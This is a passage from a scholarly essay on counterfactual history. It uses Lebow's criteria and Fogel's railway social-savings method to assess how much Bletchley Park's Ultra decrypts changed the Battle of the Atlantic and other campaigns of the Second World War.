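Lebow, a political scientist, distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. A plausible-world counterfactual must have been technically, culturally and otherwise possible at the time, and must have a real chance of leading to the proposed outcome. Archduke Franz Ferdinand's survival meets the first condition, because his car stopped in front of his assassin only after the procession took a wrong turn. A miracle-world counterfactual need not be possible. A Cold War without nuclear weapons would require rewriting a century of science, but imagining it may still help someone judge whether those weapons kept the peace.

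A war in which Bletchley never reads naval Enigma is plausible. But only in a miracle world would nobody listen to the thousands of radio messages that fleets and armies send. Imagining that world could help with a general theory of whether interception favours attackers or defenders, but it is a poor guide to what Bletchley contributed.

Lebow thinks Tetlock and Belkin's criteria and Fearon's limit on distance are too strict. He argues that political science has hardly any established laws, and that researchers sometimes treat an ideological conviction as a statistical regularity in world politics. The most believable ways to change history are accidents, such as an illness or a last-minute change of travel plans, and no political theory predicts those. If historians could use only counterfactuals derived from good theory, they would have to give up many of the best ones.

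His own list has eight criteria. He keeps clarity, cotenability and the minimal-rewrite rule, asks only that analysts state the theories they rely on, and drops statistical consistency and projectability. Three of his additions require analysts to consider what else would have to be different for the change to happen, what else the change would affect, and whether later events would cancel it (as the atomic bomb might have done by cutting short a longer war in Europe). For instance, if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he would have been more likely than John F. Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But he would also have been more likely to send American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If the invasion had then overthrown Fidel Castro, there would have been no missiles in Cuba to bomb.

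A particular alternative history that depends on a long chain of events may be very unlikely, but this does not show that the actual history was inevitable. Analysts should therefore state whether they are predicting a specific alternative or only that history would have differed in some respect. "Without Ultra, the war in Europe would have ended in 1947" is a much stronger claim than "without Ultra, it would have ended after May 1945".

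Lebow's objection is strongest for claims about the whole war, because there is no established relationship between intelligence and the length of wars. It is weaker for claims about the Atlantic, where many convoys sailed and both sides kept records. Analysts can check claims about shipping against those records, so they have little reason to give up the two criteria he drops.

### How close Bletchley came to failing

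Hinsley imagined a war in which the Allies never read the ciphers. He said in 1993 that this was no huge assumption, because the ciphers "nearly escaped effective exploitation".

He had good evidence for the German machines. Mathematicians found the first Enigma solutions by hand, using German operators' mistakes, and the air force's signalling was sloppier than the other services'. Progress on the navy and army keys depended on captures. Codebreakers worked out how Fish operated because the Germans had sent a long series of experimental transmissions before bringing it into service. A little more care by the Germans might have kept several of these ciphers secure for much longer.

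Hinsley called the Italian C-38 cipher machine "a baby really compared with the Enigma", and Bletchley was reading its traffic about six months after its introduction. He thought Ultra kept Rommel out of Egypt chiefly by helping the British sink his supplies at sea, and C-38 decrypts were a major source for those attacks. His argument that the war would have been much longer without Ultra therefore starts by assuming that Bletchley failed to read the machine cipher it was most likely to break.

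Bletchley was also much less likely to fail against every cipher than against any particular one. If it had had an even chance of failing with each of the air force, navy and army keys, Fish and the C-38, and these chances had been independent, it would have failed with all five about 3 per cent of the time. The chances were not independent, because a failure to build the bombe would have affected all the Enigma keys, but that failure would not have protected the C-38. Hinsley said that the British success was "by no means fortuitous or miraculous", because the government had deliberately concentrated its code-breakers in one place and given them what they needed.

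Judgements about near misses are also unreliable. Tetlock (1998) found that experts rejected claims that history had almost gone differently when such claims threatened their view of the past, and accepted them when they protected a failed forecast. In an experiment that Lebow describes, researchers asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when all the more violent endings had become impossible. The two questions are logically the same, but the experts saw more room for chance when they answered the second. Hinsley had an obvious reason to see failure as close, since a narrow escape makes Bletchley's achievement more impressive. His choice of words may not deserve too much weight either, because he did not know the talk would be published in *Cryptologia*, according to a letter to the journal included in *The German Enigma Cipher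 Machine*.

He needed this defence less than he thought. Fearon argued that whether a cause had to occur has no direct bearing on what it caused. Virmajoki gives the example of 1,000 bacteria that double every hour. There cannot be 8,000 of them after two hours, but if there had been, there would clearly have been 16,000 an hour later. Near misses have a practical advantage, because the analyst usually has to change fewer other things to bring them about.

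### What else would have to change

An analyst could start by removing the Polish contribution. Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of the German military Enigma in the 1930s and passed their results to Britain and France in 1939. Without those results, the British would have lost valuable time but would probably have succeeded eventually. Hinsley thought the Polish machine helped the designers of the British bombe only a little, and he estimated that the British version was about fifteen times as powerful. Removing the Polish work also changes events years before most of the effects, which leaves more time for other differences to develop.

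If German operators had made fewer mistakes, more keys would have stayed secure. But a navy that trained its operators to be that careful would probably also have sent fewer and shorter messages, which would have made direction finding harder too. An estimate that used this world for comparison would therefore credit the decrypts with some of the value of direction finding.

Failed captures would have fewer side effects, because a raid can fail without changing German procedures or the weather. However, Hinsley helped to arrange captures because he knew what the code-breakers lacked, so one failure would probably have led to another attempt and a later break. An analyst who wants a world where naval Enigma stayed secure throughout the war has to assume repeated failures. That world is less likely but still coherent.

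The effects of failure also spread between theatres. If Bletchley had not read the C-38, the 21 U-boats Germany sent to the Mediterranean might have stayed in the Atlantic, and an estimate of Atlantic losses that ignored them would be too low. The British would also have lost the Enigma messages of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. These messages warned of arriving spies and helped the British use some of them to send false reports to Germany.

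### A specification

The following version removes only naval Enigma, which keeps the side effects small and makes the best use of the shipping records.

1. Change: from 1 June 1941, the Allies read no message on any German naval Enigma key, including Shark.
2. Reason: British attempts to capture naval key material fail, as do later attempts, and the bombes cannot find the settings without it. The Germans learn nothing from these attempts.
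3. Held fixed: the Allies read every other cipher on the dates when they actually read it, and the B-Dienst keeps its actual access to Allied convoy ciphers. The weather, shipbuilding and the development of radar and direction finding follow their actual course. The 21 U-boats still go to the Mediterranean, because the C-38 decrypts still lead to the loss of Axis supply ships.
4. Allowed to change: commanders on both sides may respond to events, but only with forces that they had or could have obtained, and only on information available to them in this world. The analyst lists each response and gives a reason for it.
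5. Result to estimate: the tonnage that U-boats sink in the North Atlantic in each month from July 1941 to May 1943, given as a range.
6. Stopping point: 31 May 1943. Any claim about the date of the invasion of France or of the German surrender needs a separate argument, with the range of tonnages as its starting point.

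## What would have taken its place: railways and other sources of intelligence

An analyst who imagines history without a technology, but ignores what people would have used instead, will usually exaggerate its importance. Robert Fogel, an American economic historian, built his early work on this point, asking how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways. Hinsley mentioned studies of this kind as a warning against counterfactual history, but they contain a careful method of accounting for substitutes.

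### Fogel's America without railways

When Fogel began his research, few historians doubted that railways had been indispensable to American growth. The economist W. W. Rostow listed the United States first among the countries where the influence of railways had been "decisive". The evidence looked strong. Boats carried six times as much freight as railways in 1851–52, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats, and many canals had gone out of use.

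Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, replied that a technology can take over a market with only a small advantage. Suppose a Chicago merchant makes nine cents on each bushel of wheat he sends east by water. If a railway carries it for two cents less, his profit rises by 22 per cent, so he has a strong reason to switch. Yet if every wheat merchant switched, the country would gain only $3.3 million a year, out of a national product of about $12 billion. The amount of freight on the railways therefore shows very little about how much the country needed them.

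His measure of need was the social saving:

Social saving = (cost by the alternative − cost by rail) × quantity carried by rail

This is the extra cost of sending the same goods between the same places without railways. Fogel knew it overstated the loss, because farmers and merchants would have changed what they sent and where. He accepted the bias because it worked against his argument. If even an exaggerated figure was small, railways could not have been indispensable.

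He started with the long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork from ten Midwestern markets to the cities of the East and South. His estimate of the social saving depended almost entirely on what would have replaced the railways. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by rail. If wagons had been the only substitute, the social saving would have been about $4 billion, or more than a third of national product. But all ten Midwestern markets were on navigable water, as were 39 of the 43 most important destinations, counting seven on waterways that railway competition had put out of use.

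Boats actually charged less per ton-mile than railways. Even though the average water route was 1,574 miles long and the average rail route 926, Fogel's first calculation showed boats to be $38 million a year cheaper. He then added the costs that water freight rates left out:

| Extra cost of using water | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Cargo lost on the way | 6 |
| Moving goods between vessels | 16 |
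| Larger stocks in eastern cities | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Public spending on rivers and canals | 18 |

These turned the $38 million advantage of boats into a $70 million advantage for railways, about 0.6 per cent of national product. The largest item, and the most ingenious estimate, covers the slowness of boats and the closure of the northern routes for about five months a year. Fogel pointed out that merchants could have dealt with both problems by keeping half a year's shipments in eastern warehouses, and he worked out the interest and storage charges. Earlier writers had thought these problems ruled boats out.

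In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Fogel added the short journeys between farms and markets, where the alternative was often a wagon. Pricing every wagon journey could give the absurd result that a railway was worth more to a field than the crops grown there. So he also made a second estimate, based on the value of the land that farmers would have abandoned. In a review of the book, Lance Davis puts this loss at 2.1 per cent of national product, or 1.0 per cent if Americans had built more canals and better roads. Fogel planned 37 such canals, totalling 5,000 miles, and checked their routes and gradients on detailed maps.

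Leunig (2010) reports in *Social Savings* that Fogel's highest total for all freight, excluding passengers, was 4.7 per cent of national product. Davis describes the result as a three-month delay, meaning that without railways Americans would have reached the income of 1 January 1890 by 31 March. But Fogel's 1962 paper gives three months as the effect of losing 1 per cent of national product, and only for the long-distance farm trade. At the same rate, 4.7 per cent would mean a delay of about fourteen months, which is much longer but still far from making railways indispensable.

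The book also tested the idea that railways created American industry by buying its iron, coal and machinery. According to Davis, Fogel found that railways accounted for less than 3 per cent of the change in manufacturing.

### What happens when traffic falls

The social saving assumes that people would ship the same quantity at any price. Suppose railways carry 100 million tons at $1 a ton, and boats would charge $3. At a fixed quantity, the social saving is 100 million × $2, or $200 million.

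Now suppose that the higher price would cut traffic to 60 million tons, along a straight demand line. Shippers of those 60 million tons each pay $2 more, which costs them $120 million. The other 40 million tons no longer travel. Some of those shipments were worth almost $3 to the people who sent them and others barely more than $1, so the average loss on each is half of $2. That adds $40 million, for a total of $160 million:

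Loss = (3 − 1) × 60 million + ½ × (3 − 1) × 40 million = $160 million

The social saving exaggerates the benefit of a new technology more when the difference in price is larger. Leunig calculates that, if total spending stays the same whatever the price, the true benefit is 69 per cent of the social saving when the new technology halves the price, and only 26 per cent when it cuts the price to a tenth. Fogel later accepted that he should have estimated how traffic responded to price. Under the same assumption about spending, his agricultural figure falls by 28 per cent.

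*The Impact of Access to Rail Transportation on Agricultural Improvement* (2012) links at least a quarter, and possibly two thirds or more, of the growth in farmland in the American Midwest during the 1850s to the arrival of railways.

### The critics

Other objections concern Fogel's prices. He used freight rates to measure cost, but a railway with no competitor can charge far more than it spends. He also assumed that water transport would cost the same per ton no matter how much traffic moved to it. Crowding might have made canals more expensive, or heavier traffic might have paid for bigger and cheaper boats. Fogel expected a bottleneck only on the Erie Canal, which was carrying about a third of its capacity. Such judgements can change the answer a good deal. Albert Fishlow, using the same general method, got about twice Fogel's figure for 1890.

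Paul David made a more damaging criticism in 1969. Cheap transport lets a factory sell to a larger market, and if larger factories produce more cheaply, their customers gain too. The social saving leaves this gain out. David suggested that the full benefit might be ten times as large, though he named no industries in which this had happened. Leunig gives a plausible example, the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. Such a business needed fast, reliable nationwide delivery, which canals could not provide.

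Estimates for other countries roughly support Fogel's emphasis on substitutes. In Brazil and Mexico, which had few canals, the social saving was between 20 and 40 per cent of national income. Fishlow found the same pattern inside the United States, where the main lines supplied only 8 per cent of the total saving because they mostly ran where water transport was already good. But the estimate for China in 1933 is only 0.5 per cent, possibly because China had built too few railways for them to matter much. A small social saving can mean that a country had good alternatives or that it made little use of the technology.

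### Why later estimates are larger

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, replaced Fogel's freight bill with the price of farmland. Simply comparing counties with and without a railway would not have worked, because a new line hundreds of miles away could also bring a county new customers or new competitors. They therefore worked out the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and combined the results into a measure called market access. In a simplified form, the market access of county c is:

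MA(c) = the sum, over all other counties d, of L(d) × τ(c,d)^(−θ)

L is the population of the other county, τ is the cost of trading with it, and θ measures how quickly trade declines as that cost rises. If θ were 2, doubling the cost would cut that county's weight to a quarter of what it was.

Between 1870 and 1890, land values rose most where market access did. Land values are a good measure of the benefit because land, unlike workers and money, cannot move to a better-connected county. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have reduced the value of farmland by 60 per cent. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck, 2025) puts the annual loss at 3.2 per cent of national product, compared with Fogel's 2.7 per cent (0.6 per cent for long journeys and 2.1 per cent for short ones). The two methods produce similar totals but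 different conclusions about what could have replaced the railways. Donaldson and Hornbeck found that extra canals and better country roads would have recovered little of the loss.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, got a much larger answer by dropping the assumption, shared by Fogel and by Donaldson and Hornbeck, that the economy was efficient. In an efficient economy, a business expands until spending another dollar adds only a dollar of output, so the savings on inputs offset almost all of a small loss of output. But census records showed that manufacturers in the average county spent about 80 cents for every dollar of revenue. High prices or difficulty in borrowing may have kept them from expanding. When railways encouraged these businesses to grow, the value of their output rose by more than their costs, and this surplus did not show up in freight bills or land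 prices.

In the invented example, suppose each of the 40 million tons that no longer travel would have supported production worth $2 more than its inputs. The economy then loses another $80 million, which raises the total from $160 million to $240 million. This is more than the original $200 million, so the social saving is no longer an upper limit. A fall in traffic makes Fogel's estimate too high if only the shippers' losses count, but it can make the estimate too low if production depends on that traffic.

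Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimated that without railways, US productivity would have been 5.5 per cent lower if the population had stayed the same, on top of the direct cost of more expensive transport. The loss rises to 26.7 per cent if people could have left, or never arrived, until real wages returned to their actual level, which would have made the population 66 per cent smaller. Most of the increase from Fogel's figure therefore comes from allowing the population to shrink. They think the true response lay between these extremes, and a population a third smaller gives a loss of 14 per cent. Their results also depend on how inefficient the rest of the economy was. If only manufacturing had a gap between output and cost, the 26.7 per cent loss falls to 16.5 per cent.

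They also estimated that Fogel's canals would have prevented only 12 per cent of the larger loss, while railways charging twice their actual rates would have prevented 67 per cent.

Swisher (2017), in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, asked whether anyone would have built the canals in Fogel's network. Fogel drew up his network as a planner might, whereas Swisher simulated companies that built only what would be profitable. These companies built far more canals than existed in 1861, but still left many places poorly connected, because a company could not charge for all the trade that its canal made possible elsewhere. Simulated output in 1861 was typically 45 per cent lower than with both canals and railways. Swisher treats this loss as an upper limit, because transport is the only source of growth in his model. When he used Fogel's method to measure the loss on a typical simulated network,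 it was less than 10 per cent.

| Estimate | What can change without railways | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel, long-distance farm trade | Goods go by water and wagon, in the same quantities | 0.6% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | People and production move, and land loses value | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Production moves between counties | 5.5%, plus the direct cost of transport |
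| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same real wages | The population falls by 66% | 26.7% |
| Swisher, for 1861 | Companies choose which canals to build | 45% |

### An inventory for Ultra

Applied to Ultra, Fogel's question becomes how much more it would have cost to land the same cargoes in Britain without naval decrypts. That cost includes wider effects, so the price of a sunk tanker and its oil understates the loss if the sinking also leaves a bomber force without fuel.

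The inventory below covers the Atlantic from June 1941. The times are rough judgements.

| Substitute | What it could replace | How soon | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction finding | Approximate positions of U-boats that transmit | At once from shore; by 1943 on many escorts | Radio stations, ship sets and operators |
| Traffic analysis | Estimates of how many boats are at sea and how active they are | At once, improving with practice | Listeners and analysts |
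| Air reconnaissance | Counts of boats in port, sightings at sea | At once near land, later in mid-ocean | Aircraft that other commands want |
| Prisoners | Knowledge of equipment and tactics | Weeks after a sinking | Little money, but the Allies must first sink a boat |
| Agents | Warning of departures | Hours or days | Danger to the agents |
| Radar | The final search for a boat on the surface | From 1941, with setbacks | Aircraft, sets and training |
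| More escorts | Safety for convoys that meet U-boats | Weeks if transferred, about a year if new | Weaker defences elsewhere, or shipyard space |
| More merchant ships | Lost carrying capacity | A year or more | Steel, labour and crews |

### Sources that already existed

An existing source could have replaced decrypts if it was already providing the same information, as air reconnaissance did before Mareth, or if the Allies could have got more out of it. A HistoryNet article on the Allied rooms that tracked U-boats calls direction finding more reliable than Enigma decrypts. This is true of its availability, because bearings kept coming in when a change to Enigma shut the code-breakers out. But a typical fix from shore covered about 200 times the area of a typical decrypted position, and it came only after a boat had transmitted. A decrypted order could show where a patrol line was going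 to form, but direction finders could not locate a boat waiting silently in that line.

Direction finding was therefore a better substitute in a convoy battle than in planning a route. *High-Frequency Direction Finding in the Royal Navy* (Redgment, 1995) describes how the navy fitted it to escorts as well as shore stations. A U-boat that reported a convoy could then reveal its bearing to the ships it was following. The American escort carrier *Bogue* got its first U-boat on 22 May 1943, after its aircraft followed such a bearing.

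Traffic analysis means studying who transmits, when and how often, without reading the messages. It could show that many boats were at sea, but the Germans could send signals to mislead the analysts. In late May 1943, Dönitz ordered 16 boats south towards the Azores and left three behind to transmit as if nothing had changed. On 5 June the Admiralty still believed that about 20 boats lay between Newfoundland and Greenland.

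Aircraft could photograph harbours and count the boats in them, but the open ocean was much harder to search. In 1941, aircraft from Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force that protected shipping, failed to meet distant convoys nearly 80 per cent of the time, according to a study by Timothy Walton. Convoys were large groups of friendly ships, so a U-boat trying to hide must have been even harder to find. Each chance to attack a U-boat took 55,000 hours or more of work by aircrew and ground staff. To make up for lost decrypts with longer searches, Britain would have needed to multiply that effort.

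Prisoners could explain how a new torpedo worked, but by the time they reached an interrogator their knowledge of other boats' positions was out of date. Agents had fresher information. According to Weapons and Warfare, the Germans found documents at a French Resistance radio station showing that the Allies were learning when U-boats left port and whether they were heading for the North or South Atlantic. Vice-Admiral Erhard Maertens, who was investigating whether Enigma was secure, thought such reports would let the Allies estimate U-boat movements fairly accurately. He had already cleared Enigma in 1941, so he had a reason to exaggerate what other sources could do. Departure reports also could not include orders that a boat received after sailing.

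Sources other than Ultra did much better against targets on land than against U-boats, because a coastal gun stayed in place and a U-boat might be hundreds of miles away a week later. Until the end of 1943, Ultra gave little help with German strength in northern France because the forces there used telephone and telegraph lines. As Hinsley describes, the Allies learned from agents, the Resistance, captured documents and photographs that the defences were growing, and in January 1944 they doubled the length of the planned invasion front.

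### What the Allies would have had to build or improve

Radar could find a surfaced U-boat in darkness or cloud, but only once an aircraft was within range. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3* dates the start of metre-wave airborne radar to early 1941. The Germans captured a set in spring 1942 and then fitted U-boats with receivers that warned of its signals. According to Walton, using this radar by day came to put the Allies at a disadvantage, until a new set on a different wavelength restored their lead. Without decrypts, Britain might have relied more on radar, but that would also have given Germany more reason to counter it.

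Some of the best improvements were cheap. In 1941 Coastal Command assigned a small group of scientists to study its operations. They found that in about 60 per cent of sightings the U-boat had seen the aircraft first, so they recommended painting the undersides and sides of the black aircraft white. Crews were also setting depth charges to explode 100 or 150 feet down, though many targets were still at or near the surface. A 250-pound charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet, so the scientists recommended a setting of 25 feet. Partly because of such changes, the share of attacks on visible U-boats that ended in a sinking rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944.

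Britain made these improvements even with Ultra, so an analyst should assume it would have made them without Ultra too. The improvements count as a response to losing Ultra only if there is reason to think Britain would then have made them sooner. That is possible, since white paint and a different fuse setting required no new invention, but the claim needs evidence of what delayed the changes.

More escorts could have protected convoys that failed to avoid the U-boats. In March 1943 there were so many U-boats that Hinsley thought evasive routing had become impossible. From the end of that month, stronger escort forces attacked them near the convoys, and the number of ships sunk in convoy fell by two thirds. In 1941, however, the Admiralty had few escorts to spare. It could have transferred some from other routes within weeks, but that would have left ships on those routes exposed. Escort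 carriers, small aircraft carriers that the Allies converted from merchant ships, were not ready in time. Bad weather in the North Atlantic also limited their use, and in March 1943 it kept *Bogue*'s aircraft lashed to the deck.

New merchant ships could have replaced some of those lost, but not the drowned crews or the cargoes. If Hinsley is right that Ultra saved about 350 ships in late 1941, the Allies would have needed to build that many more to end up with the same fleet without it. American yards did not launch the first Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship designed for rapid production, until September 1941. In the meantime, Britain could have imported less or used up its stocks. Fogel's merchants could have prepared for winter by filling their warehouses every autumn, but Britain would have needed to build up its reserves before it knew that the decrypts were not coming.

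The specification for a war without naval Enigma rules out a larger building programme. An analyst who wants to include one should make a second estimate and state which other ships, tanks or aircraft the Allies would have given up for it.

### Substitutes that depended on Ultra

Removing one source can also make another less useful, much as Swisher's canals and railways depended on each other. On 12 June 1943, aircraft from *Bogue* sank U-118, a minelayer that was refuelling other boats. Decrypts had revealed the plans for the meeting, and direction-finding bearings helped the aircraft find the boat. A historian who counted this as a success for direction finding would overestimate what it could have done by itself. Tracking-room staff also learned from decrypts how U-boats usually behaved, which helped them interpret vague bearings. If Bletchley had never read naval Enigma, they would have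 had the same bearings but understood them less well.

The substitutes for Ultra were weakest in the second half of 1941, when escorts were scarce and aircraft rarely sank the U-boats they attacked. They were much stronger by the summer of 1943. Hinsley considered the victory of 1943 more crucial than that of 1941, and he may be right. But Ultra could still have made more difference in 1941, because the Allies had so few alternatives then.

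## Following a decrypted message to its effect

A decrypt was more likely to matter when it had few substitutes, but many decrypts still changed nothing. Russell (1980) points out in *Ultra, and the Campaign Against the U-Boats in World War II* that even messages read promptly were often weather or fuel reports from U-boats nowhere near a convoy.

For a decrypt to affect an outcome, the Allies had to intercept the message, break it in time and deliver it to someone who could use it. That person had to believe it, have the forces to act on it, and not already know the same thing from another source. If any of these conditions was not met, the decrypt made no difference to that outcome, although it may have taught the code-breakers something useful for later.

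| Link | Record that would show it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted | The listening post's log | The Germans used a telephone line, or no station heard the signal |
| Broken in time | The times of origin and relay on the decrypt | Code-breakers found the setting after the event |
| Delivered | The sender's log of messages to commands | There was no secure link, or the commander was not cleared to see Ultra |
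| Believed | Appreciations, minutes and letters | The commander trusted other evidence more |
| Acted on with forces at hand | Orders, war diaries and ships' tracks | No ships, aircraft or troops were near enough |
| Not already known | Patrol reports and direction-finding fixes, with times | Another source had given the same information |

The recipient's belief in the message is usually the hardest link to document. In 1992 Hinsley said there were few contemporary accounts of what recipients thought of Ultra, though a year later he said records of their discussions were frequently available. Historians often have to infer belief from the order that followed, which is risky because the commander may have had other reasons for giving it.

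### Too late to help

Convoy SC48 left Nova Scotia for Liverpool on 5 October 1941. By the morning of 12 October, Bletchley had the Enigma settings for 10 October, and at 8.30 staff began to decipher and translate the messages sent on the 10th. According to Oehlen, who follows Rohwer's account, Bletchley told the Operational Intelligence Centre at 10.40 that four U-boats threatened the convoy. Half an hour later the Centre advised Washington to divert it, and by 13.15 the convoy had received new orders. The messages were about two days old, but the convoy had not yet reached the U-boats.

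On 15 October the convoy ran into another boat, U-553, by chance and lost three ships. Bletchley had read the orders to U-553 and the boats around it 26 hours too late.

Showing that the delay led to the loss of three ships would require more evidence. The orders would have had to show that U-553 was close to the convoy's route, and they may not have, since the meeting was accidental. The effect of the successful diversion is equally uncertain. The convoy might have slipped past the four U-boats on its old course, and the new course might have taken it towards U-553. A historian could investigate both possibilities by plotting the two courses against the U-boats' logs.

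Even a quickly decrypted message could come too late. In February 1943 the Allies were reading German messages about convoy ON 166 within about a day, while some 20 U-boats gathered to attack it. Russell doubts that the Americans could have done much more even with no delay, because a convoy had to turn away before the U-boats were close enough to catch it. Whether a decrypt is in time therefore depends on what the recipient needs to do, since a warning that comes too late to divert a convoy may still allow time to send aircraft.

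### Good information and too little force

In May 1941 the British had full and timely details of the German plan to invade Crete from the air, but the island still fell. Hinsley recalled that people at Bletchley felt strongly, for the first time in the war, that commanders had misused their work. After seeing more of the evidence, he thought their judgment was "possibly" wrong.

If the defenders misread or mistrusted the decrypts, better use of them might have saved Crete. If they understood the decrypts but lacked the men and weapons to stop the invasion, Bletchley could have done nothing more to help. To decide between these explanations, a historian would need to know what the island's commander received, how he placed his troops, and whether he could have placed them better.

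Hinsley thought the decrypts were useful because they helped the defenders inflict extremely heavy losses on the Germans, even though the Germans won. Crete is therefore a reasonable example of intelligence increasing the winner's losses, but a poor example of intelligence deciding a battle.

The number of decrypts does not show how Ultra's effect changed in the Mediterranean, because British forces became weaker and then stronger again while the decrypts kept coming. In late 1941, C-38 decrypts helped the British raise the share of Rommel's supply ships they sank from 20 to 50 per cent. Germany responded by sending aircraft and U-boats, which neutralised Malta, the island from which the British attacked the supply route. Bletchley continued to read more C-38 messages each month, but they were now of little use. After resupplying Malta, the British destroyed 33 per cent of the cargo and 41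 per cent of the fuel sent to Rommel in the second half of August 1942.

Those sinkings also affected the battle of Alam Halfa, where Rommel attacked at the end of August. The British had known his exact plan since about 17 August, yet they did not defeat him in the field. Hinsley attributes Rommel's withdrawal after two days to the loss of his supplies, so by this account the decrypts about ships mattered most.

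### Evidence that commanders discounted

In September 1944, Allied airborne troops failed to secure a bridge over the Rhine at Arnhem in the Netherlands. That December, a German offensive in the Ardennes, a wooded region of Belgium and Luxembourg, took the Allies by surprise. Hinsley thought they might have avoided both reverses if they had considered Ultra more carefully. He also thought a more forceful bombing campaign against German oil supplies might have shortened the war, but the Allies disagreed about what the intelligence meant.

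Such judgements are easier to make afterwards. At its peak, Bletchley produced about 90,000 Enigma and Fish decrypts a month. Someone who knows that the Germans attacked in the Ardennes can pick out the messages that pointed to an attack. A fairer test would read everything that Allied headquarters received in the preceding weeks, including messages that pointed elsewhere, and ask what a careful reader should have concluded. If the evidence was ambiguous, the commanders' scepticism was less of a mistake.

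Whoever was at fault, the information did not prevent either setback. Ultra might have been more valuable if it had been used better, but that missed benefit doesn't belong in a claim about its actual effect.

### The secrecy rules

Sometimes the Allies believed a decrypt and had the forces to act on it, but held back. If their ships and aircraft had kept appearing at secret German meeting places, the Germans might have changed their ciphers. The Admiralty therefore directed that the source "must never be jeopardized" by an operation that might arouse suspicion. Oehlen reports that in some cases the Allies acted on Enigma information only if air reconnaissance or a precise direction-finding fix had revealed the same position. The staged aircraft sightings in the Mediterranean were also meant to protect the source. The British also spread a rumour that they had a new radar that could detect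 U-boats at very long range.

The British had reason to be careful about how they used decrypts. In June 1941 they used them to severely damage the fleet that supplied German warships and U-boats at sea. Russell thinks the operation was so successful that it may have endangered the source. The German naval staff investigated, but blamed spies and chance.

The rules could also keep the Allies from making useful attacks. Ralph Bennett, a historian who had served at Bletchley, considered them the most likely reason why the British did not sink more Axis tankers in the Mediterranean. In 1944, after a series of successful attacks, Andrew Cunningham, the head of the Royal Navy, advised suspending operations against U-boats for a time. Oehlen also finds statistical signs of restraint in attacks on U-boats, but knows of no systematic count of the opportunities that the Allies passed up. An unused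 decrypt does not prove restraint, because the Allies may have had no ship or aircraft within reach.

The need for a second source makes it harder to tell whether the Allies would have had the information without codebreaking. A file may contain both a decrypt and an aircraft sighting of the same convoy. The aircraft may have found the convoy independently, or commanders may have sent it there because of the decrypt.

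In November 1941, after British forces had sunk two Axis convoys bound for Benghazi in Libya, Churchill worried that a naval signal from Malta had put the secret of the decrypts at risk. Stewart Menzies, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, assured him that the signal was based on an aircraft sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded" with the decrypts (International Churchill Society, 2013). His reply addressed Churchill's concern about security but doesn't explain why the aircraft was there. The order that sent it would be better evidence. The sighting was probably independent of the decrypts if the aircraft flew the same patrol every day, but probably not if a new order followed soon after the decrypt.

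US Navy analysts had the same problem when they studied the Atlantic for the Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase* (1952), also known as SRH-368. Between December 1942 and May 1943, the Allies diverted all but one of the convoys on the main route between North America and Britain, most of them several times. About a fifth of the diversions were clearly responses to known or suspected U-boats. But the analysts could not attribute the warning in any of these cases to decrypts rather than to direction finding or air reconnaissance.

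Hinsley, by contrast, held Ultra "solely responsible" for the success of evasive routing. He may be close to the truth, since the substitutes for Ultra were weak and it may have been deliberately left out of the routing records. But these records can't establish that Ultra was solely responsible.

### Alamein, July 1942

Before the battle of Gazala, the British had a month's notice that Rommel would attack towards the end of May 1942, but they learned nothing from decrypts about how he would do it. Bletchley's access to the army keys improved in early June. On 11 July the authorities made a rare exception to their rules by letting staff in Cairo decrypt messages in a key shared by the German army and air force, which saved time. By the middle of the month, the British could read every enemy cipher in use in the African fighting, though not all of them quickly or completely.

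Commanders needed time to learn how to use so much information. In Hinsley's view, they learned too slowly to save the port of Tobruk or avoid a retreat to Alamein, but by July they were using the information well enough to stop Rommel there. This is the basis for Auchinleck's judgement that Rommel would otherwise have reached Cairo.

Auchinleck was a good witness in some respects. He gave this opinion at the time, knew which of his decisions had relied on decrypts, and was crediting Bletchley with a success he might have claimed for himself. But he could not know how much further Rommel's army was able to go. Hinsley agreed with Auchinleck, but his lecture does not match particular decrypts with the orders that followed. According to Langhorne, Hinsley often made the more modest claim that Rommel would have reached Alexandria, which is much closer to Alamein than Cairo is. What losing Egypt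 would have meant for the war is a separate question.

The Germans had obtained a copy of the US military attaché's cipher and were reading his messages, but they lost this source in June, at about the time British access to German army messages improved. The difference between Rommel's success at Gazala in May and his failure at Alamein in July may therefore owe something to both changes. Auchinleck may still be right about what would have happened in July without Ultra, but the contrast between the two battles is weak evidence for his answer.

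### Panzer Group West, 10 June 1944

An attack in Normandy is much easier to trace. On the morning of 10 June 1944, four days after the Allied landings, decrypts revealed the location of Panzer Group West's headquarters, which commanded the German armoured striking force. Allied aircraft destroyed the headquarters later that day. According to Hinsley, this ended German hopes of a concentrated counter-attack that would cut the Allied bridgehead in two.

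The decrypt arrived while the headquarters was still in place, the Allies already controlled the air, and the result was clear within hours. The location came from air force keys used by liaison officers and parachute units. Other high-grade decrypts could not easily have supplied it, because the teleprinter link used by the German commander in the west had become unreadable and Bletchley did not read the new army Enigma keys regularly until 17 June. A historian would still need to check whether photographs or direction finding had already located the headquarters.

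The effect on the bridgehead is less certain. Hinsley writes that the raid "finally extinguished" German hopes, which suggests those hopes were already fading. To credit the decrypt with saving the bridgehead, one would have to show that the counter-attack would have had a good chance of succeeding if the headquarters had survived.

### The U-boat tankers

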